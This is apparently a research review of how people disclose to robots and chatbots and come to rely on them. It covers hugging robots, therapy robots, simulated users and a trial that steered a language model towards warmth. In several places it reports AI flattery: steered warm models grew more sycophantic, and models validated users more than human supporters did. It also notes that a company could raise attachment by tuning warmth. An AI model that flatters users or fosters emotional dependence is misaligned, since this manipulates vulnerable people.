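Most ratings of Study Bot started fairly close to people's ratings of their own companions, fell in the second week and then recovered. The high initial ratings seem to carry over from existing habits, since people who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly. The dip looks like novelty wearing off, and the recovery resembles what de Graaf and colleagues saw with robots in homes. Ratings of Mitsuku did not recover over seven conversations, perhaps because the scripted chatbot soon ran out of new things to say.

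Hwang and colleagues describe the ratings as converging from the third week, meaning that for most measures the gap between Study Bot and people's own companions had begun to close. They also project that the ratings would match after two to four more conversations, but they get this by extending a U-shaped curve fitted to a few weeks of data. Such a curve rises ever more steeply, so extending it further would soon put Study Bot's ratings above those of people's own companions, and eventually off the scale.

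Dropout may have contributed to the recovery in ratings. Only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and Hwang and colleagues say that less engaged participants were more likely to leave. Dropout probably doesn't explain all of the recovery, because 15 of the 26 departures came between the first and second weeks, when ratings were falling.

Self-rated depth of disclosure rose by 0.36 points between the first week and the fourth. It was still lower than disclosure to people's own companions, and the remaining gap was statistically significant. Hwang and colleagues classify this measure as diverging, which does not fit their weekly averages.

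Withdrawal, meaning how troubled people thought they would be if they could not use the chatbot, hardly changed. It was the measure in the study closest to emotional reliance, so people reported deeper disclosure without expecting to miss the chatbot more. But these participants still had their own AI companions, so losing Study Bot would have mattered little to them. Someone with only one chatbot might have answered differently.

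In their survey of people about their own AI companions, Hwang and colleagues analysed engagement and several aspects of disclosure together, and only engagement consistently predicted attachment and dependence. They suggest that companionship may deepen through sustained interaction even if a user never says anything very personal. If so, this would count against the idea that disclosure is the main route to reliance.

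However, the study's definition of engagement includes "mutual information disclosure", so some of the influence attributed to engagement may come from disclosure itself. A survey taken at one moment also cannot rule out that the dependence came first.

### How large the changes are

Modern chatbots have not repeated the steady decline that Croes and Antheunis saw with Mitsuku. Random recruits disclosed somewhat more to the DeepMind chatbot each day, though the topics may account for part of the increase. Disclosure can therefore rise even among people who did not seek out a companion. This makes it less likely that self-selection alone explains the Replika results, and more likely that Mitsuku's limitations caused much of the decline in the earlier study.

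The increases in self-rated depth are small and similar across the newer studies. On seven-point scales, depth rose by 0.11 points per conversation for the DeepMind chatbot and by an average of 0.12 for Study Bot. Self-rated disclosure to Pepper rose by 0.07. The questions and the gaps between conversations differed, so the order of these figures means little. But a text chatbot without a face or voice produced changes of about the same size as a humanoid robot on a video call.

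If the DeepMind trend continued, a typical user would need about nine more conversations to move up one point on the scale. As with Pepper, participants differed from one another by more than the average change, so a user who confides in a chatbot on the first evening is more likely to be someone who confides easily than someone who has gradually opened up to it.

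## Experiments on play, listening and reciprocal disclosure

Studies of repeated conversation show whether disclosure changes over time, but they are weak evidence about which features of the machine cause it. To test a feature's effect, researchers give different groups of people versions of a robot or chatbot that differ in one respect. Most of these experiments last a single session, so they are better evidence about what prompts people to start talking than about why they continue.

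### Hugs, games and dancing

Play might lead people to disclose more, since people who are enjoying themselves may be less guarded. Three papers come closest to testing this. *Robot reciprocation of hugs increases both interacting times and self-disclosures* (Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues) studied a robot that hugs people. *Benefits of an Interactive Robot Character in Immersive Puzzle Games* (Lin, Ng and Sebo, 2022) compared a robot guide with a human one in a game resembling an escape room. *Getting acquainted* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) reports two studies of children meeting a robot for the first time.

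| Experiment | Participants | What differed between groups | Sessions | Measure of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging robot | 48 adults | No hug, a hug the robot did not return, or a hug it returned | One | Share of personal topics |
| Escape-room guide | 42 young adults | Robot or human guide | One | None |
| Children, first study | 30 children | How often the robot shared the child's tastes | One | Number of statements |
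| Children, second study | 75 children | Calm or lively robot | One | Number and intimacy |

The hugging robot, Moffuly, was a teddy bear two metres tall. A hidden operator chose what it said, mostly invitations to talk about whatever was on the participant's mind. Everyone talked to it for ten minutes and could then stop or carry on for up to ten more. People whom Moffuly hugged back stayed much longer than the others, and more of the topics they raised were personal. People who hugged the robot without being hugged back behaved much like those who did not hug it.

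However, the groups did not differ significantly in how personal their topics were during the first ten minutes. The extra disclosure came in the optional time, so the returned hug may mainly have made people want to stay. People who stayed longer didn't always say more. One man turned his back to the robot, asked it to hold him from behind, and said nothing for the rest of the session.

The measure was also coarse. Any topic that touched on the participant's private life counted as disclosure, so talking about a cycling holiday scored the same as talking about failing an entrance exam. The transcripts contained only 289 topics, or about six per person, so one or two could change a person's score a lot.

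It isn't clear that affection caused the effect. While hugging people, Moffuly patted them on the back when they finished speaking, and every 30 seconds if they spoke for longer. Shiomi and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the pats as a sign to keep talking, like a nod. The hug and the pats always came together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People also rated the robot about equally whether or not it had hugged them, which makes it less likely that they talked more because they liked it more.

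In the escape-room experiment, each player acted as a detective on a kidnapping case and could ask "Agent Lee" for hints. Agent Lee was either a small tabletop robot or a 20-year-old actor, who also operated the robot and followed the same script in both roles. Players felt less judged by the robot (2.1 on a seven-point scale) than by the actor (3.3). They also felt more connected to the robot.

But players were not significantly more comfortable with the robot and did not ask it for significantly more hints. Asking for a hint means admitting to being stuck, so it was the closest the experiment came to recording disclosure. The actor was also an odd comparison, because some players found him "overly formal" and "very synthetic", and someone who could talk normally might have seemed less judgmental. Both groups played the same game, so the result cannot show whether playing made anyone less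 guarded.

The second study of children has the same problem. All 75 children played a short tickle game, in which the robot laughed when they touched it, and watched it dance to "Gangnam Style". Only the robot's liveliness varied, with the lively version speaking faster and louder and making bigger gestures. Children made about 27 statements about themselves to the calm robot and 22 to the lively one. Their answers to the calm robot also scored slightly higher for intimacy, though the intimacy was mild. For example, liking France because Disneyland is there earned two points, and liking it because an aunt lives there earned three.

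Ligthart and colleagues expected extraverted children to open up more to the lively robot and introverted children to the calm one, but they found no sign of this. Children may have said more to the calm robot because it waited longer before treating a pause as the end of an answer, which gave them more time to talk. The dance also came before the conversation with the lively robot but after the conversation with the calm one, so some children may still have been too excited to say much to the lively robot.

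*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) reviews an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which people in high-stakes job interviews were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot than in a warm, cheerful one. A job interview is an unusual setting, though, and the same people might prefer a different personality in an AI companion.

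No experiment seems to have compared a group using a playful robot or chatbot with a group using a plain one over repeated sessions. The claim that "repeated playful exposure" makes people disclose more therefore combines findings from separate experiments. Participants talked with Pepper repeatedly, but these conversations were interviews about their lives rather than play. Moffuly gave participants affectionate touch only once.

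Other studies don't show whether playfulness leads people to confide in chatbots either. Kirk and colleagues varied humour over repeated conversations, but only together with warmth and claims about feelings. *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other* found that the chatbot Mitsuku joked more than its users did, but the study didn't vary how much Mitsuku joked. Some people who use chatbots for entertainment come to describe them as friends, but that doesn't show that the fun made them confide.

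### Listening

If Moffuly's pats worked by encouraging people to go on, other signs of listening should work too. The children's robot used several. Children added something only 21% of the time after it said "uhuh", but 85% of the time after it said something like "Go on. Tell me more". The difference is unsurprising, since "uhuh" does not ask for an answer, but it suggests that a plain invitation to continue is effective.

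In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) tested listening more directly. Sixty adults each answered nine questions from a robot, beginning with whether they would like to be famous and going on to their most terrible memory and whose death in their family would disturb them most. For one group, the robot only asked the questions. For a second, it also reacted while they spoke, with fitting remarks such as "oh wow!" or "oh no". For a third, it did this and then gave a short, nonjudgmental reply, written by the language model GPT-4o, that reflected their answer back.

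The median amount of speech was 249 units in the first group, 500 in the second and 626 in the third. Tran and colleagues call these units utterances, but numbers this large for nine answers look more like word counts. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant. GPT-4o was instructed not to ask questions in its replies, so extra questions from the model should not explain why people said more.

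The evidence on depth is weaker. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 3 for the information, thoughts and feelings it revealed, and an ordinary comparison of the three groups found no significant differences. A test for a steady increase from the first group to the third was barely significant for information (p = 0.049) and feelings (p = 0.046). The median rating for feelings rose from 1.44 to 1.76, but part of that increase could be due to length, since a longer answer can include more feelings.

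People in the third group rated the robot much higher for paying attention, but they felt no closer to it. On two measures of closeness, the median was 2 out of 7 in every group. Yet people who had a good listener said about two and a half times as much as those who did not. This is a reason to be careful about treating the amount people disclose as a sign of attachment, at least after one conversation.

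### Machines that disclose

A machine can also encourage disclosure by talking about itself. Moon (2000) found that people revealed more to a computer after it had revealed something to them, and Lee and colleagues (2020) found that people disclosed more to a mental health chatbot that talked about itself. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), however, the benefits reported in such research depend on whether the machine's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

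*Dialoging Resonance* (2021) compared recommendation chatbots that talked about themselves by stating facts, giving opinions or expressing emotions. People were most engaged with the chatbot that expressed emotions, and found it warmer than the one that stated facts. Opinions without emotion did not clearly help.

In *Better Data from AI Users*, researchers put their own version of a smart speaker in children's homes and tested two techniques borrowed from counselling. In one, the speaker described something in the home as if it had experienced it. In the other, it talked about what the child might be thinking or feeling. Both led children to disclose more. The second technique is closer to empathy than to self-disclosure, so a machine may not need to invent experiences to encourage children to disclose.

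The first study by Ligthart and colleagues suggests that agreement helps too. The robot asked 30 children about their favourite things and followed each answer with a made-up anecdote. With half of the children, it always claimed to share their favourite. With the other half, it never did, and about one time in five it named a different favourite. The researchers expected the second, more varied robot to draw out more, but children made a median of 10 statements to it and 13 to the robot that always agreed. Children also felt more similar to the robot that agreed, although both groups enjoyed their conversations equally.

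In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), people disclosed less to a robot when it disclosed more about itself, rather than reciprocating. The experiment had 50 people sort plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes alongside a robot arm that sorted pipes and made small talk. The robot said little about itself to half of them, and with the other half it drew on fictional experiences, including conversations with other people. Disclosures made up 17% of the robot's remarks to the first group and 46% of its remarks to the second. When asked afterwards, the second group also reported disclosing less.

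The two groups spoke about the same number of words, so the difference was in content. Pineda and colleagues scored each remark as no, low or high disclosure. In their statistical model, the odds of a higher score were about 37% lower with the high-disclosure robot (a coefficient of −0.46), which they describe as less disclosure overall. However, the model also includes a separate term for how the robot's style affected people's direct responses to it, with a coefficient of 0.45. If they coded the model in the usual way, the 37% figure applies only to remarks that people volunteered, and the gap almost disappears when people were responding to the robot (−0.46 + 0.45 = −0.01). The high-disclosure robot would then have discouraged people from bringing up personal things, but not from answering.

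They offer three explanations, based partly on interviews with the participants:

- Personal stories seemed out of place coming from an industrial arm.
- People did not accept the stories as genuine, and some did not think the robot had disclosed anything.
- The robot repeated what other people had supposedly told it, so participants worried that it would repeat what they said.

The third explanation seems particularly plausible. One participant stopped talking out of fear that the robot was "just gonna share what I say to like another worker". Most of us would also become more careful around a human colleague who kept passing on other people's stories. If this explanation is right, the experiment is evidence about gossip more than self-disclosure, and it doesn't contradict the earlier findings much. The second explanation would be more of a problem for companions, because everything a chatbot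 says about its childhood or weekend is invented. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by having the same arm talk only about itself.

### A chatbot that promises to forget

People who worry about gossip might open up more to a chatbot that promises not to remember what they say, just as people sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested this idea in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*.

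In one experiment, 127 Americans chatted with one of two chatbots on two consecutive days, usually for three or four minutes each time. One chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would not remember the conversation. The other introduced itself as a companion who would get to know them, and on the second day it displayed the previous chat. Each participant had one conversation about harmless subjects such as films and cooking and another about loneliness and lost relationships, in random order.

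When the emotional conversation came first, people rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. The difference was no longer significant when the emotional conversation followed a chat about hobbies. People who began with hobbies also wanted to continue with the companion more than with the stranger, and enjoyed the emotional conversation with it more. This fits social penetration theory, in which acquaintances begin with safe subjects. One participant said that talking about books and music first had made it easier to open up.

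The order of topics therefore affects comfort even over two short conversations. It may also have affected the DeepMind study, in which the topics arguably became more personal over five days. That study also found that disclosures grew fastest when the chatbot had a memory. The two results are compatible if people find a first confession easier when the chatbot will forget it but later disclose more to a chatbot that remembers. No experiment has followed people long enough to observe such a change.

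Greater comfort did not come with significantly more writing. People wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion. The researchers chose not to read what people wrote, so they cannot say whether it was more intimate. The promise was also untrue, because the system stored what people wrote to both chatbots. The result therefore depends on what people believed, and a company could get the same effect with a promise it did not keep.

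None of the experiments so far measured emotional reliance. The closest measure is the wish to continue the conversation, but people often want to continue pleasant conversations that they would not miss the next day.

### How disclosure changes the replies

In all these experiments, researchers changed the machine and looked at how people responded. But a chatbot built on a language model also responds to what a person has already told it, so confiding in it may change how it replies. Kwok and colleagues studied this with a method called Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation (TraDE).

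One language model played all the users in these conversations, and no humans took part. Each user had a main topic, such as family or career, and an underlying fear, such as abandonment. The model followed a preset pattern of disclosure, using the four levels of depth from public information to emotional vulnerability. A second model checked whether each message had the intended depth, and the first model tried again if it did not. There were 126 conversations for each pattern and each chatbot tested.

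Kwok and colleagues took conversations that had followed different patterns and added the same message to the end of each. In one pattern, for example, the user gradually became more vulnerable, while in another the user was highly vulnerable from the start. Apart from random variation, any difference in the chatbot's replies to that message must have come from the earlier conversation.

Across four models and 26 kinds of behaviour, 119 of 832 comparisons (14%) differed significantly after correcting for the number of tests. The history therefore had some effect, but in most comparisons it made no detectable difference. It most often affected whether the model accepted or questioned the user's view of a situation, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons.

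In one case, a user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. The model Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy" after a conversation that had deepened gradually, but a "shield" against what the user was really feeling after one that had been intensely personal throughout. In this example, a history of confession made the model more likely to look for hidden meanings, not simply more agreeable.

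Changing only the deepest point of the conversation, its timing or the order of the disclosures made a difference in roughly 2% of comparisons or fewer. Changing the depth and the number of deep messages together made a difference in 20%. Kwok and colleagues conclude that accumulated disclosure matters more than any one confession, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of depth, duration and how recent the disclosures were.

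The effect can also persist after the user returns to everyday subjects. In a further test where the user first became more vulnerable, 30 of the 38 differences present at the end of that part were still detectable after four messages on everyday subjects, at a little over half their original size. One simulated user told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about having panic attacks, then discussed schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later mentioned having to find a project's marking criteria, the model advised them to stop and ask a trusted adult for help if the search set off another attack.

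The researchers also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in an existing collection of conversations. The models were more validating and agreeable than the human supporters. For several behaviours, including whether they accepted the user's view, the models differed from humans more consistently when the person seeking help moved back to lighter subjects than when they opened up. But the researchers matched these conversations only by their pattern of depth, so the subjects could be quite different.

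Three of the four language models in the main experiment also scored all of the replies. Any bias towards their own replies should mostly cancel out in that experiment, because it compared each model's replies after one history with the same model's replies after another. Using models as scorers is a bigger concern for the comparison with humans, since they might score validation differently from how people would.

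A real person might find the reminder about panic attacks thoughtful and confide more, or might regret having mentioned them and confide less. TraDE cannot show which is more common, because its simulated users stuck to their preset disclosure level whatever the chatbot said.

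## Direct comparisons of robots, voice assistants and text chatbots

The studies of Pepper and of chatbots used different topics, participants and measures, so comparing their results cannot show whether a robot's physical body affects how much people disclose. A fairer test has different machines ask people the same questions. Few researchers have done this, and most ran only one session.

### A person, a robot and a smart speaker

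Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, report three experiments in which each participant sat in a soundproof room and answered personal questions from three listeners in random order. The listeners were a man, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. The man, one of the researchers, used the same script as the machines and kept silent while people answered. He also operated both machines from outside the room, although participants believed the machines worked by themselves.

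The first experiment had 26 students, who answered one question about student life from each listener. The other two had 27 and 61 native English speakers, who answered two questions from each listener on subjects such as money, relationships and health.

| Measure | Participants | Human | Robot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 26 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Words per answer | 27 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
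| Words per answer | 61 | 127 | 86 | 85 |
| Self-rated disclosure (1 to 7) | 26 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| Self-rated disclosure (1 to 7) | 27 | 4.12 | 3.87 | 2.97 |
| Self-rated disclosure (1 to 7) | 61 | 3.63 | 3.26 | 2.98 |

People said nearly twice as much to the human as to the robot in the second experiment, and about 50% more in the third. They also said more to the human in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Politeness may explain some of the difference, since it is awkward to give a short answer to someone who is waiting for more.

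Participants gave the robot and the voice assistant answers of almost the same length, but having a body may still affect how much people say. Even in the largest experiment, the margin of error allowed for a gap in length of about a quarter in either direction.

Participants tended to feel that they had told the robot more than the voice assistant, though this difference was significant only in the second experiment. In that experiment, they rated their disclosure only after all three conversations, and Laban and colleagues suggest that participants' impressions of each listener may have affected their memory of what they had said. If so, a robot's body can raise self-rated disclosure without raising actual disclosure.

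The body also affected how people spoke. In the third experiment, the pitch of their voices averaged 268 hertz with NAO and about 211 with the smart speaker, a difference of roughly four semitones. Laban and colleagues think people may have adapted to NAO's childlike body and high voice, much as adults do with children.

These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that people confide more easily in machines. The questions were fairly ordinary, and a listener that cannot judge is presumably more useful for embarrassing subjects. The longer answers may not have been more intimate, either. In *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, participants rated their disclosures to a chatbot and to a human as equally intimate.

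### Did people raise different subjects?

Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, went back to the transcripts of the three experiments to see whether people talked about different things to different listeners. As in the QTrobot study, software grouped the answers by meaning, this time into three themes per experiment. Each listener's share of the answers did not differ significantly from a third on any of the nine themes, so the study found no evidence that people saved particular topics, such as family matters, for the human.

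This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the questions largely determined what people talked about. The themes in the first experiment (money, balancing university with the rest of life, and poor feedback from lecturers) closely match the three topics the researchers had chosen. The researchers also assigned topics to listeners at random, so each listener should have received about a third of the answers on each topic, whatever people thought of robots. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have limited what people disclosed.

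They also report that people worded their answers similarly for all three listeners. Two of their three measures of similarity gave scores from 0.79 to 0.94, where 1 means identical, but the third gave scores below 0.5. It would have been more useful to compare these scores with the similarity between answers given to the *same* listener. We can also infer little about the depth of the answers from how similar their themes were.

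### Two weeks with a robot or a chatbot

The main comparison over time comes from Kian and colleagues, who had 26 university students do daily cognitive behavioural therapy exercises at home. One exercise was to look for evidence against an unhelpful thought, and the other was to work out how to cope with a problem. A text chatbot guided 12 students, and Blossom, a small robot with a grey crocheted cover, guided the other 14. Both used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The exercises were compulsory for eight days and optional for the next seven.

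The researchers compared each student's first and last days. With the robot, the share of replies high in evaluative intimacy (thoughts and feelings) rose from 27% to 42%. With the chatbot, it fell from 20% to 12%. The difference between the two changes was:

(42 − 27) − (12 − 20) = 15 + 8 = 23 percentage points

The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 41 points, so the true difference could be small or very large. The test shows only that the two groups changed differently, not that intimacy rose with the robot or fell with the chatbot.

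Engagement followed a similar pattern. The share of replies that coders judged active rather than passive rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. Kian and colleagues found no significant effect of machine or time on descriptive intimacy (sharing personal facts). Averaged over both days, 29% of replies to the robot and 21% of replies to the chatbot were high in descriptive intimacy, so a larger study might have found a difference here too.

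The study suggests that people open up to a robot and lose interest in a chatbot, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this interpretation.

The scores are very sensitive to single replies. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same students, gives an average conversation length of about 12 turns, so one more intimate reply would raise a session's score by at least eight points. The chatbot group's whole decline amounts to at most about one reply per conversation.

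Using only the first and last days adds to the problem. The study ran during the last two weeks of the semester, and some students had exams near the end. In the optional week, students used the robot on 2.1 days on average and the chatbot on 3.7, so many must have had their last conversation before the final day. Some came back only when something was wrong, and one said, "When I feel crappy that day, I go to Blossom." A last conversation chosen for that reason would contain more emotion than a compulsory one. Analysing every session would show whether there was a steady trend.

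The first day may also have been unusual, since students in the robot group said they had felt nervous and hesitant at first. Part of the later rise may have been recovery from that awkward start. Two weeks is also too short to tell how students would have behaved once they were used to having a robot on the desk.

The groups also differed in anxiety. Before their first session, students in the robot group averaged 66 on an anxiety questionnaire, against 47 in the chatbot group. Kian and colleagues attribute this to nerves about using a robot, but that explanation is doubtful because the gap was nearly as large before the seventh day's session, when the averages were 56 and 39. Students in the robot group may have been more anxious in general, and so had more to confide as exams approached.

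GPT-3.5 also had limitations as a chatbot. It kept no memory between sessions, sometimes ended them too soon and, according to one student with a robot, "always suggested to calm down". Both groups used the same model, but the robot group criticised it less. A likeable robot may have made up for dull conversation in a way that a text box could not. If so, a better model would narrow the gap. In the much larger DeepMind study, people's disclosures to a newer text chatbot increased over five days. The decline that Kian and colleagues saw among 12 students is therefore poor evidence that people generally confide less in text chatbots over time.

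The limited choice of exercises may also matter. Students had only two, and some grew tired of them or ran out of problems to discuss. Users of AI companions can talk about whatever they like, or play a game instead.

### Both groups typed

Kian and colleagues had all the students type, whether they were talking with the robot or the chatbot, because the seven speech-recognition programs they had tried all worked poorly with the variety of accents on campus. Typing also meant that nobody could overhear the students' answers, and it made the groups easier to compare.

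The robot read each of the model's replies aloud before the text appeared on the screen. While it waited for an answer, its head rose and fell as if it were breathing. The chatbot's replies appeared only as text. The difference in disclosure could be due to the robot's voice, its body or both, but it cannot be due to students finding it easier to speak than to type. The 2025 paper on disclosure attributes the difference to the body. In the companion paper, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the body from that of the voice, and suggest adding a chatbot that speaks.

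Unlike the Pepper studies, the companion paper includes a group with no listener, in which twelve more students typed their answers into a worksheet. On a questionnaire about general psychological distress, the worksheet group's average fell from 64 to 46 over the study and the robot group's from 67 to 59, while the chatbot group's barely changed. The groups were tiny, and the researchers tested each group's change separately, not whether the changes differed between groups. Still, the result hints that people can benefit from putting their problems into words without getting a reply.

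### What a body contributes

*Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007) came closer to isolating the effect of a physical body. In the study, 113 people took part in a health interview lasting about 13 minutes. The interviewer always spoke and the participant always typed. The interviewer was either an animated character, shown on a monitor or life-size on a large screen, or the robot on which the character was modelled, seen over a live video link or in the same room.

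Some questions were about bad behaviour, such as deliberately hurting someone's feelings. People wrote the following average numbers of words about their own:

- 29 to the character on the monitor
- 23 to the life-size character
- 16 to the robot on video
- 16 to the robot in the room

People disclosed less to the robots, even though they liked the robots more and spent about a minute longer with them. Powers and colleagues think the robots made people more worried about being judged. Missing data left only about 90 people in this analysis, and the groups did not differ significantly in whether they admitted to bad behaviour at all. But the lower disclosure to robots fits the earlier finding that students were less embarrassed in front of a plain box than in front of a robot.

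People disclosed about as little to the robot on video as to the one in the room, so sharing a room with a robot may matter less than knowing that it is a real object. This finding matters for interpreting the Pepper experiments, in which participants saw the robot over video.

The effect of a robot's body differed across the three comparisons. NAO's body made no detectable difference to how much people said, and the interviewing robot's body seems to have made people say less. Blossom's body, together with a voice, was associated with more intimate replies by the end of two weeks. One possible explanation is that a robot makes people self-conscious at first, and that this wears off simply as they get used to it. A single-session experiment would then miss the benefits of a body. But Blossom was also designed to look cute and unthreatening, and its users were doing therapy exercises instead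 of answering questions about their misdeeds. The voice may also explain the more intimate replies. An experiment with repeated sessions and a talking chatbot as a third group could distinguish these explanations.

### What speaking and typing contribute

"Voice" can mean that the machine speaks, that the user speaks, or both. Schroeder and Schroeder (2018), in *Trusting in Machines*, tested the two separately. They stopped 304 people on a street near a university in California and asked them to chat with Cleverbot, a chatbot app for phones. They randomly assigned each person to talk or type, and the app to talk or type back. Participants then read a list of 12 kinds of access or information, such as their location, email or credit card number, and ticked the ones they would give the app.

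People who spoke to the app were willing to share more than people who typed. Whether the app replied by voice or text made no detectable difference. If the same were true of confiding, Blossom's voice probably wouldn't explain its success, and letting students speak might have raised disclosure in both groups. But being willing to share a credit card number is very different from admitting to loneliness. The conversations were also brief, and users mostly asked set questions, including a request for a joke.

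The American Marketing Association's *Do We Reveal More or Less About Ourselves* (2022) describes a framework in which speaking to technology can either raise or lower what people choose to tell it. Speech also reveals things that people do not choose to tell, through background noise and tone of voice, such as a shaking voice when someone says "I'm fine".

Privacy could also lead people to disclose either more or less by voice than by text. People can type on a crowded bus or beside a sleeping partner, where they might not want to speak. *Speaking in Private* reports three studies in which people expected stricter privacy for what they said aloud than for what they typed. This may mean that speech feels more personal and that people would feel more betrayed if a company shared a recording than a chat, but the studies don't show that people disclose less when they speak.

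Typing also affects the measures. Participants spoke to Pepper at about 140 words a minute, far faster than most people type, so their word counts aren't directly comparable with those of chatbot users. But people who type can pause and revise, which might make it easier to write at length about something painful. None of these studies compared the depth of spoken and typed disclosures to the same machine. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared text with voice in a four-week trial of ChatGPT, but focused mainly on outcomes such as loneliness.

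The effects of cost and availability also remain untested. Each Blossom robot cost about $450 with its small computer, and the researchers had only 15, whereas a chatbot runs on a phone that its user already owns. These experiments removed much of that practical difference because the researchers supplied the machine and set the schedule.

### Why less disclosure could still mean more reliance

That practical difference could matter more for emotional reliance than how much people disclose in one conversation. Someone who wakes up anxious at three in the morning or has an argument at work can turn to a chatbot within seconds, whereas a robot sits on a desk at home. If people come to rely on whatever relieves distress when they feel it, they have far more chances to make a habit of using the chatbot, and to use it before a friend can answer the phone.

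Frequent use can also make up for shallow conversations. At the rates Kian and colleagues recorded on the last day, and assuming sessions of equal length, a student would need three or four sessions with the chatbot to give as many intimate replies as in one with the robot. Users of a companion app could easily have that many conversations in an evening. They might also become reliant without disclosing that much, since engagement predicted dependence more consistently than disclosure did in the survey of Replika and Character.AI users.

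The therapy study provides weak evidence of the same thing. In the optional week, students used the chatbot on more days than the robot, although they were telling it less about their feelings. The difference in days was not statistically significant, and more frequent use does not necessarily mean dependence.

A robot could also produce stronger reliance. One student described Blossom as "like a friend or a pet", while another said of the chatbot, "There is nobody there." People may miss a robot more because they can see the empty place where it stood. The researchers could have tested this by asking students, when the study ended and again a few weeks later, how they felt about giving up Blossom or the chatbot. None of these comparisons measured distress at losing the machine, or whether people had begun to confide less in other people.

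## Randomised trials of emotional reliance

Kirk and colleagues measured how people felt about losing an AI by asking participants in their trial, every Friday for four weeks, to rate how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They had randomly assigned each participant a warmer or colder version of the same model, so they could test whether the AI's manner affected that sadness.

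### Steering a model towards friendship

Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final day. They chatted with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model made by Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomised the model's manner, the subject matter (emotional and personal topics, or British policy), and whether the model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. Participants chose each day's topic from a list of 25.

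The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, gradually revealed more about themselves and acted as though they cared about the bond. The relationship-avoiding versions were formal and detached. To control this, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer until it produces a reply. Using about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a detached one, the researchers trained a fixed list of numbers that works like a dial. Adding it to the model's own numbers at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes detached replies more likely:

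steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The trial used five settings of λ. The model avoided a relationship at −1 and −0.5, behaved as usual at 0, and sought a relationship at 0.5 and 1.

Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can override them during a conversation. The researchers simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. Models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

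The warm settings were not unusual. The researchers rated 100 models from various companies on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about λ = 0.28, slightly warmer than unsteered Llama.

Steering also changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The warm versions were therefore probably more flattering too, so we cannot tell from the trial whether people grew attached to the warmth or to the agreement.

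### Appeal faded while sadness grew

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, which looks like the novelty effect, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Roughly half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to the relationship-avoiding versions, much as the mere exposure effect would predict. The two types showed no detectable difference in how helpful participants found them.

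Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points per week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Over the month, it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI.

Most of the rise came in the last week, however, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. In earlier weeks, they had answered the question knowing that the conversations would resume on Monday. People may have been attached for some time and noticed it only when they faced separation, so the trend is poor evidence that attachment grew steadily. The 6-point difference between warm and cold versions doesn't have this problem, since both groups faced the same ending.

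People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points per week, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with healthy human relationships, in which the early excitement also fades but the bond deepens.

Both appeal and attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking AI, and the most intense version put some people off. If the result applies to other models, a company could increase attachment by making a typical 2025 model somewhat warmer, but making it as warm as possible might go past the peak.

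The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness than those who left (66 points against 36). But goodbyes were not significantly more common with the warm versions than with the cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. The researchers suspect these people were curious about how such a formal system would respond. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

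Memory had no detectable effect on how much people enjoyed the conversations, and it moved them only 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, compared with 14 points for warmth. In the Google DeepMind trial, memory also had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the chatbot.

### Comfort with disclosure did not track sadness

The two main parts of the experiment had quite different effects on attachment:

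| Rating (0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
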